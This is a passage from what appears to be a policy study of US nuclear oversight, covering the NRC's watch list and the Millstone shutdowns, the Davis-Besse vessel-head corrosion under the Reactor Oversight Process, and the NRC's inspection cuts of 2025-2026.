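In January 1997 the NRC had 14 reactors on its watch list, the most since 1988. Over 11 years it had listed 41 reactors, or 37 percent of those in the country, and 24 of them had stayed on the list for two years or more. Senators Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut and Joseph Biden of Delaware had asked GAO why some plants declined so far under federal supervision. GAO studied Millstone, Salem in New Jersey and Cooper in Nebraska, interviewing inspectors and utility managers and reading years of inspection records. Because it chose plants that had already failed badly, its findings are weak evidence of how the NRC treated an average plant.

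They found that the NRC had put plants on its watch list too late or not at all. The NRC's senior managers first discussed Salem in January 1990 and came back to it seven more times before listing it in January 1997. By then its owner had kept both reactors shut for more than a year and a half. The managers admitted that they should have acted much earlier. Cooper received three trending letters in a row and shut down for nine months in 1994 and 1995, but never made the list. Some of its safety systems had been out of order since the plant opened in 1974. The NRC had assumed through the 1970s and 1980s that Cooper was an above-average plant, so it rarely did special inspections there.

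The auditors thought the NRC had been too trusting. A utility in trouble would announce an improvement plan or replace some managers, and the NRC would wait to see whether that worked. At Millstone, according to the NRC's inspector general, it took "a year or two" to judge each plan, and by then the company would have another. NRC officials were also confident that a reactor's backup systems kept it safe even when several other systems had faults. They told GAO that none of the deficiencies at the three sites had been serious enough to justify closing a running plant.

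GAO now counted only one order to shut down a running plant, the one for Peach Bottom, rather than five. The NRC pointed to five other orders, but GAO replied that the owners had shut those plants down before the orders came.

The NRC also no longer assessed plant managers, though most people in the industry considered poor management the main cause of decline. It had removed these assessments from its inspection guidance in the early 1990s, and its officials said they lacked the skills to judge managers properly. INPO's evaluators did judge managers, and faulted them, for instance, after marsh grass clogged Salem's cooling water intake in April 1994. GAO recommended that the NRC make assessing management a mandatory part of its inspections, though INPO had been complaining about this kind of federal involvement.

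### Why critics called the list subjective

The NRC had never precisely defined what put a plant on the list. In 1996 it hired the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to examine the process. The consultants found unclear criteria, a lack of rigor and some confusion among NRC managers about their own role. They called the process highly subjective and identified 10 unlisted plants whose performance indicators resembled those of plants on the list.

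Better indicators alone would not have solved this. Utilities supplied most of the numbers, and the NRC made no concerted effort to verify them. An NRC study compared two reactors with similar indicators, one on the watch list and the other on the agency's list of good performers for almost four years. The official who conducted the study explained that managers at the well-regarded plant reported more minor events than managers elsewhere did. If the NRC had compiled its watch list from the numbers alone, it could have penalized that plant for reporting candidly.

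Unclear criteria can strengthen or weaken a background threat. A manager who does not know what would put a plant on the watch list may take more care to avoid it. But a manager who sees similar plants stay off the list may conclude that listing depends on luck or on good relations with the regional office, and put more effort into reassuring the NRC than into repairs.

### What listing cost a utility

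No published study appears to isolate the effect of listing on share prices, borrowing costs or later performance. The closest research on share prices concerns equipment failures and accidents. *Stock Market Reaction to Nuclear Reactor Failures* (Rothwell, 1989) examined automatic shutdowns after equipment failures between 1978 and 1985. Compared with a portfolio of nuclear utilities, the owner's daily return fell by 0.24 percent after two trading days, then rose by 0.24 percent four trading days later. For a company worth $2 billion, the initial drop would be about $5 million. Investors apparently considered a single breakdown minor once they knew more about it.

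Investors seem to have cared more about a bad relationship with the regulator. *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island* accidents on American utilities found that, among companies with a lot of nuclear capacity, those already in trouble with the NRC lost more on the stock market. This fits what William Lee apparently said in 1980, that the commissioners' reaction would affect a utility's ability to raise money. But the study looked at reactions to an accident somewhere else, so it cannot show how investors would react to a plant being put on the watch list.

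Northeast Utilities, Millstone's owner, lost more than a third of its market value in the months after the NRC put the plant's three reactors on its watch list in January 1996. One reactor was already idle, however, and the other two had shut down by the end of March. Millstone supplied about a quarter of the company's power, so the shutdowns alone gave investors good reason to sell.

The effect on performance is just as hard to isolate. The NRC's analysis found that many listed plants had declined noticeably one or two years before the agency listed them. A plant listed near its worst point would probably have improved somewhat even without being listed. Researchers could compare listed plants with the 10 similar unlisted ones that Arthur Andersen identified, which form a rough comparison group because the listing process was inconsistent.

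### Private warnings at Millstone

Northeast Utilities adopted a cost-cutting strategy in the mid-1980s. The NRC's managers first discussed Millstone in June 1991, after about two years of decline at all three reactors. That August, a company task group reported a lack of trust between employees and managers. In June 1992 the NRC's executive director wrote to each member of the board of trustees about the agency's reservations, and the NRC's files contain the chief executive's reply.

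When INPO evaluated Millstone that October, its evaluators saw a senior control room operator reading a newspaper while Unit 3 was changing operating modes. They also saw someone from outside the operations staff walk into the control room, use the plant computer to look up a restaurant menu, take notes and leave. They told the company to make the control room more formal. They also said it had done too little to reduce its liquid radioactive waste, whose volume and radioactivity had been among the highest in the industry for six years.

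The NRC's public assessment for February 1992 to April 1993 rated the professionalism of Unit 3's operators "very good" and called the plant's control of radioactive releases "highly effective". Public Citizen published the discrepancies between the NRC's and INPO's assessments in 1993, and Senator Lieberman wrote to the NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, that December asking for an explanation. Selin replied that the two organizations had different missions, and that the NRC did not evaluate some matters of excellence as long as a utility met the rules.

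That is a reasonable answer about the waste, because a plant can release more than its peers and still stay within legal limits. It is less convincing about the newspaper, because the NRC had told its inspectors to make sure that control rooms were free of reading material unrelated to work. Selin promised to check whether the Millstone inspectors had followed the NRC's instructions for reading INPO's evaluations, and to send Lieberman the results in about three weeks.

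It is unclear what the company did about INPO's criticisms. The best evidence is indirect and comes from an NRC special inspection in May 1996, which found that internal audits and third-party reviews had generally identified weaknesses well, but that managers had often responded slowly and incompletely. Those reviews may have included INPO's, since the NRC's inspection manual uses "third party" for INPO as well as for contractors. The public extracts from the 1992 evaluation do not mention the faults in design records and refueling that later kept Millstone shut, so INPO may have missed them too.

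Between May 24 and August 5, 1993, workers at Millstone Unit 2 tried about 30 times to seal a leaking valve while the reactor was running. They damaged the valve so badly that the company had to shut the reactor down anyway. The NRC's senior resident inspector had recommended a shutdown, but regional managers overruled him because they saw no regulatory basis for one. The NRC's former executive director for operations told GAO that he would have ordered an immediate shutdown if he had known. The NRC later fined the company $237,500.

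In February 1994 the company's new chief executive, Bernie Fox, visited Selin and spoke about the need to cut costs and get more output from the plants. Selin suggested that it might be time to review Millstone's improvement plan, according to Baker's *Notes from February 23, 1994 Drop-In Visit* (1994). In March 1995 NRC officials met the trustees. The company then replaced many senior managers, but the NRC did not get the changes it wanted.

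### From a refueling complaint to a Commission vote

The crisis began when George Galatis, an engineer at the company, objected that workers refueling Unit 1 were moving the whole reactor core into the storage pool, which the plant's licensing documents did not properly allow for. Newly removed fuel is hot, so a full core puts a much greater load on the pool's cooling system than part of one. In November 1995, while Unit 1 was shut for a planned refueling, the NRC arranged a public meeting at short notice in Waterford, where the plant is located. Its investigators had found possible violations, and on December 13 the NRC required the company to explain, before restarting Unit 1, how it would comply with its license.

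In January 1996 the NRC put all three Millstone reactors in Category 2 of its watch list. *Time* magazine then made the plant's whistleblowers its cover story. In June the NRC moved the reactors to Category 3. By then the company had shut down the other two, each because of a fault in its safety equipment.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | November 4, 1995 | February 20, 1996 | March 30, 1996 |
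| Immediate reason | Planned refueling | Debris could have blocked valves in the emergency cooling system | Valves needed to seal the containment did not meet NRC requirements |
| Utility sent to manage the recovery | Carolina Power & Light | Virginia Power | PECO Energy |
| Restarted | Never | May 1999 | Summer 1998 |

The NRC issued two orders while the reactors were idle. The first, in August 1996, required the company to hire outside engineers to check that it had found and corrected its design problems. The second, in October, required it to write a plan to prevent retaliation against employees who raised safety concerns, and to pay an independent firm to oversee the plan. The NRC pointed out that the company's own studies since 1991 had found its program for handling such concerns ineffective. The independent firm, Little Harbor Consultants, surveyed the workforce and judged the company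 against 12 attributes of a strong safety culture.

Other utilities, including Virginia Power and PECO Energy, helped Millstone recover. PECO was the new name of Philadelphia Electric, whose Peach Bottom plant the NRC had closed in 1987. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Northeast Utilities' trustees gave the head of the Virginia Power team the full authority of a company officer. INPO promotes this kind of mutual help, but Northeast Utilities accepted it on this scale only once it needed the NRC commissioners' permission to restart. The industry veteran it hired to run Millstone told the NRC that the organization was as close to dysfunctional as any he had encountered.

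By May 1998 Units 2 and 3 had been idle for about 26 months and Unit 1 for more than 29. The commissioners held a day-long meeting on Unit 3 that month, and the reactor restarted in the summer. They discussed Unit 2 in April 1999 and voted to let it restart, according to Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council, or NEAC. The company decided that Unit 1 was not worth repairing.

In May 1997 the NRC had still not completed its enforcement action over violations discovered in 1995, partly because federal prosecutors were considering criminal charges. That December it proposed a penalty of $2.1 million, then a record. By the NRC's estimate, an idle plant cost its owner $249,000 to $310,000 a day, so Unit 2's outage alone cost roughly $290 million to $370 million. Repairs at Millstone cost several hundred million dollars.

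### Who bore the risk

Northeast Utilities' managers had plenty of warning that the NRC might close Millstone. MacAvoy and Rosenthal argue in *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities* (2001) that they kept cutting costs anyway because the strategy suited them. They would meet their targets if it worked, and if the NRC closed the plant, shareholders, customers and the public would bear most of the loss, and managers the least. The trustees, who should have protected the shareholders, did not restrain the managers. A consultant's report in December 1996 similarly concluded that the company's bonus plans put too much emphasis on cost and production and too little on safety.

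The earlier calculation of whether a utility would leave self-regulation treated the company as a single decision maker weighing its own expected losses. At Millstone the losses far exceeded the savings, but the people making the decisions expected to pay little of the fines or the cost of a shutdown. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Northeast Utilities Settles Nuclear Management* (1997) reported that, to settle the shareholders' lawsuit, the trustees' and officers' insurers would pay the company $25 million, less legal fees.

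INPO's method is better aimed at this problem, because an executive with a poor grade has to explain it personally to other chief executives. But in this case neither INPO's criticism nor the NRC's private letters and visits changed enough. The NRC succeeded once it had put the plant on its watch list and made the restart depend on a public vote. This supports the idea that INPO needs a federal backstop, though the NRC's own private persuasion worked no better than INPO's.

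The NRC's control over restarts probably mattered more than the publicity from its watch list. The owner itself shut down each reactor, and the NRC would have controlled the restarts even without a list. A senior NRC official told GAO that Unit 2 had been operating safely before it shut down, and that the agency became more aggressive only afterward. Salem's owner also had to make long-delayed repairs before restarting, and the NRC did not list that plant until well into its outage.

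The press may have affected the NRC more than the utility. *Millstone ghosts emerge with new problems*, an article in the local newspaper The Day, says the agency cracked down hard only after media and political pressure grew. The article wrongly credits the NRC with closing the reactors, but the dates partly support its main point. The NRC put Millstone on its watch list after the controversy had become public in Connecticut but before the *Time* story, and took its toughest measures after the story. If Galatis had kept quiet, the NRC might have kept waiting for the next improvement plan.

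Millstone was therefore both alarming and reassuring to other utilities. The NRC could keep a plant shut for years, but it had first tolerated about five years of known decline. It also lacked some of the knowledge it needed to act sooner. Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chairman in 1997, said the agency had stopped inspecting plants against their original designs too early, so its resident inspectors had not realized how far Millstone had departed from its original design.

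After Millstone's failure, the NRC required every plant owner to account for its design records and began special design inspections across the country. *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (Thompson, 1997) gives a figure of 12 inspections a year, with a budget of $4.5 million for each of the first two years. It also presents the commissioners with options for new rules on all plants. One company's conduct had revived the threat of regulation for the whole industry, which gave the other utilities a reason to want INPO to deal with the next Millstone sooner.

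### The end of the watch list

In January 1999, GAO (1999) still called the NRC's oversight "inadequate and slow". That April, the NRC revised its senior management meeting and classified Millstone's Unit 3, which was running again by then, as a "regional focus" plant. NRC managers met again under the revised procedure on May 10 and 11, 2000, according to a letter the agency sent the company that month. The NRC was already replacing the old process with the Reactor Oversight Process, which was meant to rely less on its managers' judgment.

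## A case of failure: Davis-Besse and risk-informed oversight

The NRC started the Reactor Oversight Process in April 2000, and for almost two years it gave the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio the best rating in every category. In March 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water.

### Why the NRC changed its oversight

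The new system replaced the NRC's periodic public assessments, such as the one that had praised Millstone's operators, as well as the watch list. King (2026) recalls in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that critics found those assessments inconsistent, highly subjective and hard to follow.

The utilities wanted a more predictable regulator. In 1998 their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, proposed an oversight system built on numerical indicators. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico chaired the subcommittee that wrote the NRC's budget. He later said that he had told the agency's chairman, Shirley Jackson, that same year that he was ready to cut the budget by a third unless the NRC changed its approach. The NRC's staff presented the new system to the commissioners in January 1999.

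The old assessments deserved much of the criticism, so the NRC might have replaced them anyway. But if INPO's authority depends on utilities' fear of the NRC, Congress can weaken that authority by making the NRC less frightening.

### Colors, risk and the response table

Risk-informed regulation means focusing on the faults most likely to contribute to a serious accident. Engineers identify these faults through probabilistic risk assessment. They list the chains of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how likely each failure is, and combine the results into a core damage frequency, the estimated chance of core damage per year. For Davis-Besse, that chance was normally between 1 in 25,000 and about 1 in 15,000.

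The NRC divided its oversight into seven "cornerstones", including emergency preparedness and the integrity of the barriers that hold in radioactive material. It judges each from two kinds of evidence. Utilities report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns. More than three of these in 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year, turn that indicator from green to white. NRC inspectors supply the other evidence, and the agency colors each of their findings by its importance. Where it can calculate the effect on the reactor, it uses these limits:

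| Color | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1 million |
| White | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The calculation accounts for how long a fault lasted. Suppose a broken backup pump adds 4 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of core damage. If it stays broken all year, the finding is yellow. If the utility repairs it after a month, the added risk is about 3 in 1 million, and the finding is white.

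A second table, the Action Matrix, sets the NRC's response. In the original version it worked roughly as follows:

| Results at a plant | NRC response |
|---|---|
| All green | Routine "baseline" inspections; the utility corrects the faults itself |
| One or two white results in different cornerstones | An added inspection of the causes and the utility's repairs |
| Two white results in one cornerstone, or one yellow | A broader inspection and a meeting with senior regional managers |
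| One red result, several yellow, or a weakness that persists | A wide inspection of the plant, and possibly an order |
| Unacceptable performance overall | The plant may not operate |

This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, and it lets a manager see what would trigger the next step. But the response begins only after the NRC recognizes a fault as serious. INPO's findings are not assigned colors, so they affect the table only if NRC inspectors find something that is assigned one.

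### The loss of feedwater in 1985

Davis-Besse had already embarrassed the NRC when the agency used an older style of inspection. Early on June 9, 1985, one of the two main pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators failed, and the reactor shut down automatically. The other main pump soon lost its steam supply. An operator trying to start the backup system pressed two wrong buttons, which blocked the system's water from reaching the steam generators, and both backup pumps then ran too fast and shut off. For about 12 minutes the plant had no feedwater to carry heat away from the reactor. Operators then restored it, partly by working the equipment by hand, and the core was undamaged.

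The NRC appraisal team that had missed the danger the summer before relied on the judgment of experienced inspectors. The NRC later tried to reduce the role of judgment through its Reactor Oversight Process, but relying more on judgment again would not guarantee that the agency catches the next problem.

### The bulletin and the unissued order

The lid of a reactor like Davis-Besse's, called the vessel head, has 69 metal tubes running through it. Most of these tubes, called nozzles, are for the control rods. In the spring of 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack can break a nozzle and let the reactor's pressure blow it out, leaving a hole through which cooling water escapes.

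In August the NRC sent a bulletin asking owners of similar reactors at highest risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31, 2001, or to explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, which the NRC cannot compel with a bulletin. Even so, according to GAO's May 2004 audit of the NRC's handling of the case, every owner of a highly susceptible reactor planned to meet the deadline except those of Davis-Besse and D.C. Cook's second reactor in Michigan. This is some of the better evidence that utilities will act on an NRC request before it becomes an order.

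FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown due on March 31, 2002. The NRC's staff doubted that this was safe. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The NRC had no guidance for this kind of shutdown decision, so the staff judged the plant against five safety principles from the agency's guidance on license changes. In mid-September they concluded that the plant met only one.

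On November 21 the staff sent the commissioners a draft order to shut the plant by the end of the year. About a week later the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to refuel by February 16, run the reactor at 598 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 605, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed.

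The NRC accepted the offer within days. One of its officials later dismissed the measures as "window dressing", because running seven degrees cooler for seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. The NRC's staff considered the operator more important and expected that person to have no other duties, but FirstEnergy had meant to add the task to an operator's normal work.

The draft order moved the date by six weeks, but the compromise still gave FirstEnergy most of what it wanted by letting it inspect and refuel in a single shutdown. According to GAO's figures, replacement power for a routine 42-day refueling in 2000 cost about $23 million. At that rate, a separate three-week shutdown for the inspection would have cost about $11.5 million in replacement power.

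### The disputed risk estimate

The NRC's risk estimate for the delay had two parts. It put the yearly chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious leak at 0.02, or 1 in 50. It then used FirstEnergy's estimate that such a leak had a 0.0027 chance of damaging the core:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year, or about 1 in 18,500.

Seven weeks is about 0.13 of a year, so the added chance was roughly 7 in 1 million. The NRC's written assessment gave 5 in 1 million.

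GAO compared the yearly rate with the NRC's guidance on license changes, which generally rules out an increase of 1 in 100,000 or more, and found the rate more than five times too high. The NRC (2004) objected in its reply that nobody had considered letting the plant run for a year. Averaged over the year, the increase was within the guidance. The NRC has a good point about the calculation, since a risk that lasts seven weeks is smaller than one that lasts a year. But GAO also found separate guidance for temporary changes, which treats an added chance above 5 in 10 million as unacceptable, and the NRC's own figure was ten times that.

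GAO's consultants made the more basic objection that the estimate covered a nozzle breaking off but not the corrosion of the vessel head around it, and that the NRC had not worked out how uncertain the result was. They thought a proper analysis would have shown so much uncertainty that the estimate was of little use.

### How the acid reached the lining

FirstEnergy shut the plant on February 16 and found cracks in several nozzles. In early March, workers were repairing the third nozzle when it tipped sideways. More than six inches of steel should have held it upright. After clearing away the boric acid deposits, the workers found a cavity in the steel about the size of a pineapple.

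The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which absorbs neutrons and helps control the nuclear reaction. Some of this water leaked through a lengthwise crack in the nozzle. Hot, pressurized water usually flashes into steam when it escapes, leaving dry crystals that do little harm to steel. At Davis-Besse, some of the acid apparently stayed wet under a crust of old deposits. As the water evaporated, the remaining liquid became more concentrated and corrosive. Tests had shown that such a solution could corrode steel at up to four inches a year.

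FirstEnergy later estimated the leak at 0.025 gallons a minute, or 36 gallons a day. The NRC's limit for leaks from an unidentified source was one gallon a minute, 40 times as much. The NRC allowed no leakage through the reactor vessel itself, but the plant's instruments could not reliably distinguish a leak this small from other leaks.

The corrosion had gone through all 6.63 inches of the carbon steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining. GAO put the lining's thickness at less than a third of an inch, and the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) put it at three-eighths. The lining was there to resist rust, not to hold back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling. The NRC preliminarily estimated in May 2004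 that the vessel head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

### Years of missed signs

The corrosion had been under way for at least four years and had left traces throughout the containment building. Before 1998 the building's air coolers seldom needed cleaning, but workers cleaned boric acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times with particles that included rust. According to Nuclear Engineering International, FirstEnergy acknowledged that it had noticed the signs but that "no collective significance was recognised".

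NRC inspectors knew about most of this as well. Five consecutive inspection reports in 1999 discussed leaks from the cooling system. During refueling in April 2000, the plant's staff found about 15 gallons of red-brown deposits around the vessel head and photographed them. The senior resident inspector knew of the deposits but did not tell his supervisor or look further, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, completed in September 2002. He assumed that the company would clean the head. FirstEnergy recorded that it had, but it restarted the reactor with some of the deposits still there.

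The task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed FirstEnergy for tolerating faulty equipment and treating symptoms instead of causes. The company had put off cutting larger openings in the structure around the vessel head for more than a decade, mainly because of cost, so its workers had to inspect and clean through five-by-seven-inch holes. The task force also blamed the NRC for failing to put together what it knew, and both the agency and the industry for not learning from similar leaks elsewhere.

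### Findings, replies and penalties

The NRC's own inspector general reported on December 30, 2002, that the decision to delay the shutdown "was driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. Reducing unnecessary burdens on utilities was an official NRC goal. He also accused the staff of demanding absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant. GAO later called this a catch-22, because the NRC could get proof of a leak only by shutting down the reactor and looking.

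Meserve (2003), the NRC chairman, answered for all five commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. They rejected four of the inspector general's five findings and accepted part of the other, agreeing that the staff should have documented the decision sooner and understood FirstEnergy's measures better. The commissioners denied that cost had come before safety. The staff had agreed unanimously that nozzle cracking posed no significant safety concern before February 16, and the cracks turned out to be about as large as predicted. Nobody in the agency had known about the cavity, and Meserve called judging the decision by it "Monday-morning quarterbacking."

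GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the claim about cost. The NRC had not documented the meeting where it made the decision, and took a year to send FirstEnergy its reasons. GAO recommended specific guidance on when to shut a plant, much as it had in the 1980s. The NRC replied that its existing rules were sufficient in the vast majority of cases, and that its most senior managers would have to judge the unusual ones.

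The NRC kept Davis-Besse shut for two years. FirstEnergy had to replace the vessel head, much of the plant's management and several of its safety programs before the agency approved a restart in March 2004. The shutdown cost the company about $640 million, including $348 million for replacement power.

The penalties came later and were much smaller. The NRC proposed its $5.45 million fine in 2005, and in January 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The company admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC to keep the plant running past December 31, 2001. Federal prosecutors also charged three people, two of whom were convicted and sentenced to probation and fines.

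### INPO's part

One of INPO's original purposes was to pass on lessons from one plant to the rest, but at Davis-Besse, as before Three Mile Island, the industry failed to use what it knew. Two other plants had found serious boric acid corrosion on their vessel heads in 1987. INPO had access to the same history of leaks and cracks as the NRC.

INPO's evaluations are confidential, so its record at Davis-Besse is hard to judge. It would normally have visited about twice while acid was corroding the steel. If it gave the plant good grades, its evaluators misjudged the plant much as the NRC's did. If it gave poor grades, they did not lead FirstEnergy to find the leak. The threat of NRC regulation can add weight to INPO's warnings, but it cannot help when INPO gives no warning.

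INPO responded by paying more attention to safety culture, the habits and priorities that determine whether people take a safety problem seriously. In November 2002 it sent its members a report on Davis-Besse and asked them to examine their own organizations for similar weaknesses. Two years later it published eight principles for a strong safety culture.

The NRC was slower to take up safety culture. In 2004 it rejected GAO's recommendation to assess safety culture routinely, arguing that this would be subjective and would draw it into managing plants, though it had made FirstEnergy's safety culture a condition of the restart. By 2014, according to the agency's digest, it had strengthened the Reactor Oversight Process to detect a weak safety culture.

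### Did risk-informed oversight weaken the threat?

The new system did remove some chances to catch the corrosion. It limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, and the leaks no longer appeared in the reports after April 2000. The NRC also dropped its procedure for inspecting boric acid programs, and regional offices could no longer order extra inspections on suspicion alone. The changeover began during the April 2000 refueling, and the NRC task force thought it might have distracted the resident inspectors just as the deposits were discovered.

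But the corrosion had started under the old system, which had also rated FirstEnergy a good performer. Inspectors had rarely used the boric acid procedure while they had it, and did not use it even in 1999, when they investigated acid damage to a valve at Davis-Besse. The regional office was short of staff and preoccupied with plants it considered worse. Nationwide, the NRC's inspection hours fell by more than a third between 1995 and 2001. The new process can therefore explain why the NRC did not correct its mistake after April 2000, but not why it made the mistake.

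The NRC's method failed because it treated the corrosion as too unlikely to matter. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* acknowledges that plants' safety designs had not explicitly allowed for a vessel head failing in this way. A risk estimate that leaves out a danger in effect counts that danger as zero. After French plants found cracked nozzles in the 1990s, France required such extensive inspections that plant owners found it cheaper to replace the heads. The NRC knew about the French experience but decided that the cracks were not an immediate concern.

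Critics put more emphasis on the NRC's failure of nerve. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an antinuclear group, subtitled its *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* "NRC Has a Brain, But No Spine". Its case is strongest for November 2001, when NRC staff had a written justification for closing the plant but settled for a compromise. But a shutdown on December 31 would have brought the inspection forward by only about seven weeks and, as the NRC told GAO, would have revealed the same corrosion. Nerve mattered more in the 1990s, when the agency could have insisted on better inspections of vessel heads everywhere.

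The NRC also lacked information, partly because FirstEnergy misled it. NRC staff believed that the company had cleaned the vessel head, and at the six similar reactors, small leaks on clean heads had left only dry crystals. The false statements do not excuse the resident inspector's silence about the deposits, but they suggest that the threat of regulation was credible, since employees would have had little reason to mislead an agency they thought powerless. A threat strong enough to worry a utility can also give its staff a reason to hide the evidence the NRC would act on.

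The failure of information is the most damaging one for INPO. A bolder NRC could have shut down Davis-Besse sooner once it suspected cracks, but for years neither the company nor the agency saw the leaks as a serious danger. Fear of the NRC gives a manager little reason to fix a fault that seems harmless and leaves every rating green.

### What the investigations could prove

The investigations established who had received which warnings and what the NRC left out of its calculation, but they were less able to establish motives. The head of the NRC's reactor office told the inspector general that he had never intended to issue the shutdown order, because he lacked a regulatory basis. The commissioners replied that no senior staff member remembered him raising such doubts, and said they were sure the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. Without minutes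 of the decisive meeting, neither account can be confirmed.

The courts and the NRC's own judges reached different conclusions about what David Geisen, the plant's manager of design engineering, knew. A jury convicted him of concealing facts and making false statements. The NRC had separately banned him from nuclear work for five years, but its licensing board lifted the ban because the evidence did not show, even on the balance of probabilities, that he had known the information was false.

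The outcome also does not settle whether the seven-week delay was reasonable. The reactor ran until February without an accident, but that could have happened even if the delay was dangerous. The cavity was a different danger from a nozzle breaking off, so it does not by itself refute the staff's estimate that a break was unlikely. To judge whether the NRC's risk estimates are generally too low, researchers would need to compare many of them with what later happened, including at plants where inspectors found nothing wrong.

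## Change under way: fewer federal inspections and reactor companies outside INPO

Since July 2025 the NRC has been cutting its routine inspections of American nuclear plants. If utilities follow INPO's advice because they fear the NRC, INPO should now start to lose influence. The cuts come closer to testing this than any other event since INPO's founding, although the NRC did not design them as a test and the results will take years.

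### How the NRC cut its inspections

Congress and the White House both pushed for the change. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a bipartisan law meant to speed up new reactors, required the NRC to report on how it could improve its inspections. On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the agency to make its oversight of plants less burdensome and to focus it on credible risks.

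The first cut came that July, when the NRC told inspectors to do only the minimum number of checks each procedure allowed. Early in 2026 the commissioners also made the table that links a plant's results to the NRC's response more lenient. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that several white findings together no longer trigger the broader inspection that a yellow finding does. A white finding that the utility discovers itself no longer counts toward the table, though inspectors still follow up on it.

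In February 2026 Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations, proposed the largest change since the process began. A typical site received about 2,165 hours of routine inspection a year in 2000 and about 2,012 by 2026. In his vote on King's paper, *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell called that comparison somewhat misleading because the hours had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. King's own breakdown starts from a slightly different total.

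| Area of inspection | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Utilities' handling of their own problems, performance indicators, follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The commissioners approved this 38 percent cut on March 25, 2026, with two important changes. King wanted a small engineering team to visit each site every year, and Commissioners Crowell and Matthew Marzano agreed, but the commission adopted Chairman Ho Nieh's proposal for a visit every three years. It also kept a regular team inspection of how utilities find and fix their own faults, which King had wanted to hold only when concerns arose. In *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, Obadina and Siwy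 estimate that engineering inspections would take about 117 fewer hours a year and the team inspection 35 more. That would bring the total to roughly 1,160 hours, a cut of about 42 percent, though the NRC continued to announce 38 percent.

Security inspections will use about half their previous resources. In early April the commissioners replaced eight of the eleven security procedures with two new ones, which took effect in July. After the current three-year cycle, the NRC will also stop staging its own mock attacks on plants. Each utility will run the exercise while the NRC watches, according to the commissioners' April memorandum. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that Congress had mandated the agency-led program after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

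### The evidence for lighter inspection

King argued that plants had improved much more since 2000 than inspection hours had fallen. Accident precursors, which are events and equipment failures that could lead toward core damage, had fallen by about 60 percent over 25 years. The average number of scrams, or sudden reactor shutdowns, per year had been about half as high since 2020 as in the first five years of the process. Findings more serious than green had been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014. The NRC placed 90 of the 95 reactors it rated for 2025 in its top performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

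The improvement is real, and reactor closures explain little of it. But it is weaker evidence that utilities now behave well without pressure. King attributes much of the fall in serious findings to plant modifications that made any one equipment failure less dangerous, and some of it to changed thresholds for security findings. Weaver, in *Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, partly credits equipment that the NRC ordered utilities to add after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Federal pressure therefore produced some of the improvement that the NRC now cites as a reason to inspect less. Scrams also rose slightly in 2023 and 2024.

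King's paper acknowledges that without large teams of specialists, the NRC may miss hidden design faults and could be slower to notice the early causes of decline. One of the smaller reductions is in the time inspectors spend reviewing boric acid corrosion, which ate through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse. The paper's sign-off sheet marks the NRC's Midwest region, which oversees that plant, as not concurring.

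The NRC also raised the threshold for recording a finding. In most areas an inspector must now show that a fault had an actual impact, such as disabling a safety system. Otherwise the fault counts as minor, and the utility must still correct it, but the NRC will generally not document it as a finding. The number of published findings will probably fall even if nothing changes at the plants.

### A smaller agency

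The NRC is also losing staff. It had 2,885 employees on January 19, 2025, according to its *August Senate EPW Request*. Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reports that Crowell told senators in May 2026 that 510 people had left in 16 months and 59 had joined. That is a net loss of about 16 percent. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) puts the net loss from July 2024 through June 2026 at about 500, mostly through voluntary retirement. The White House's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would cut another 196 full-time positions, according to FedScoop.

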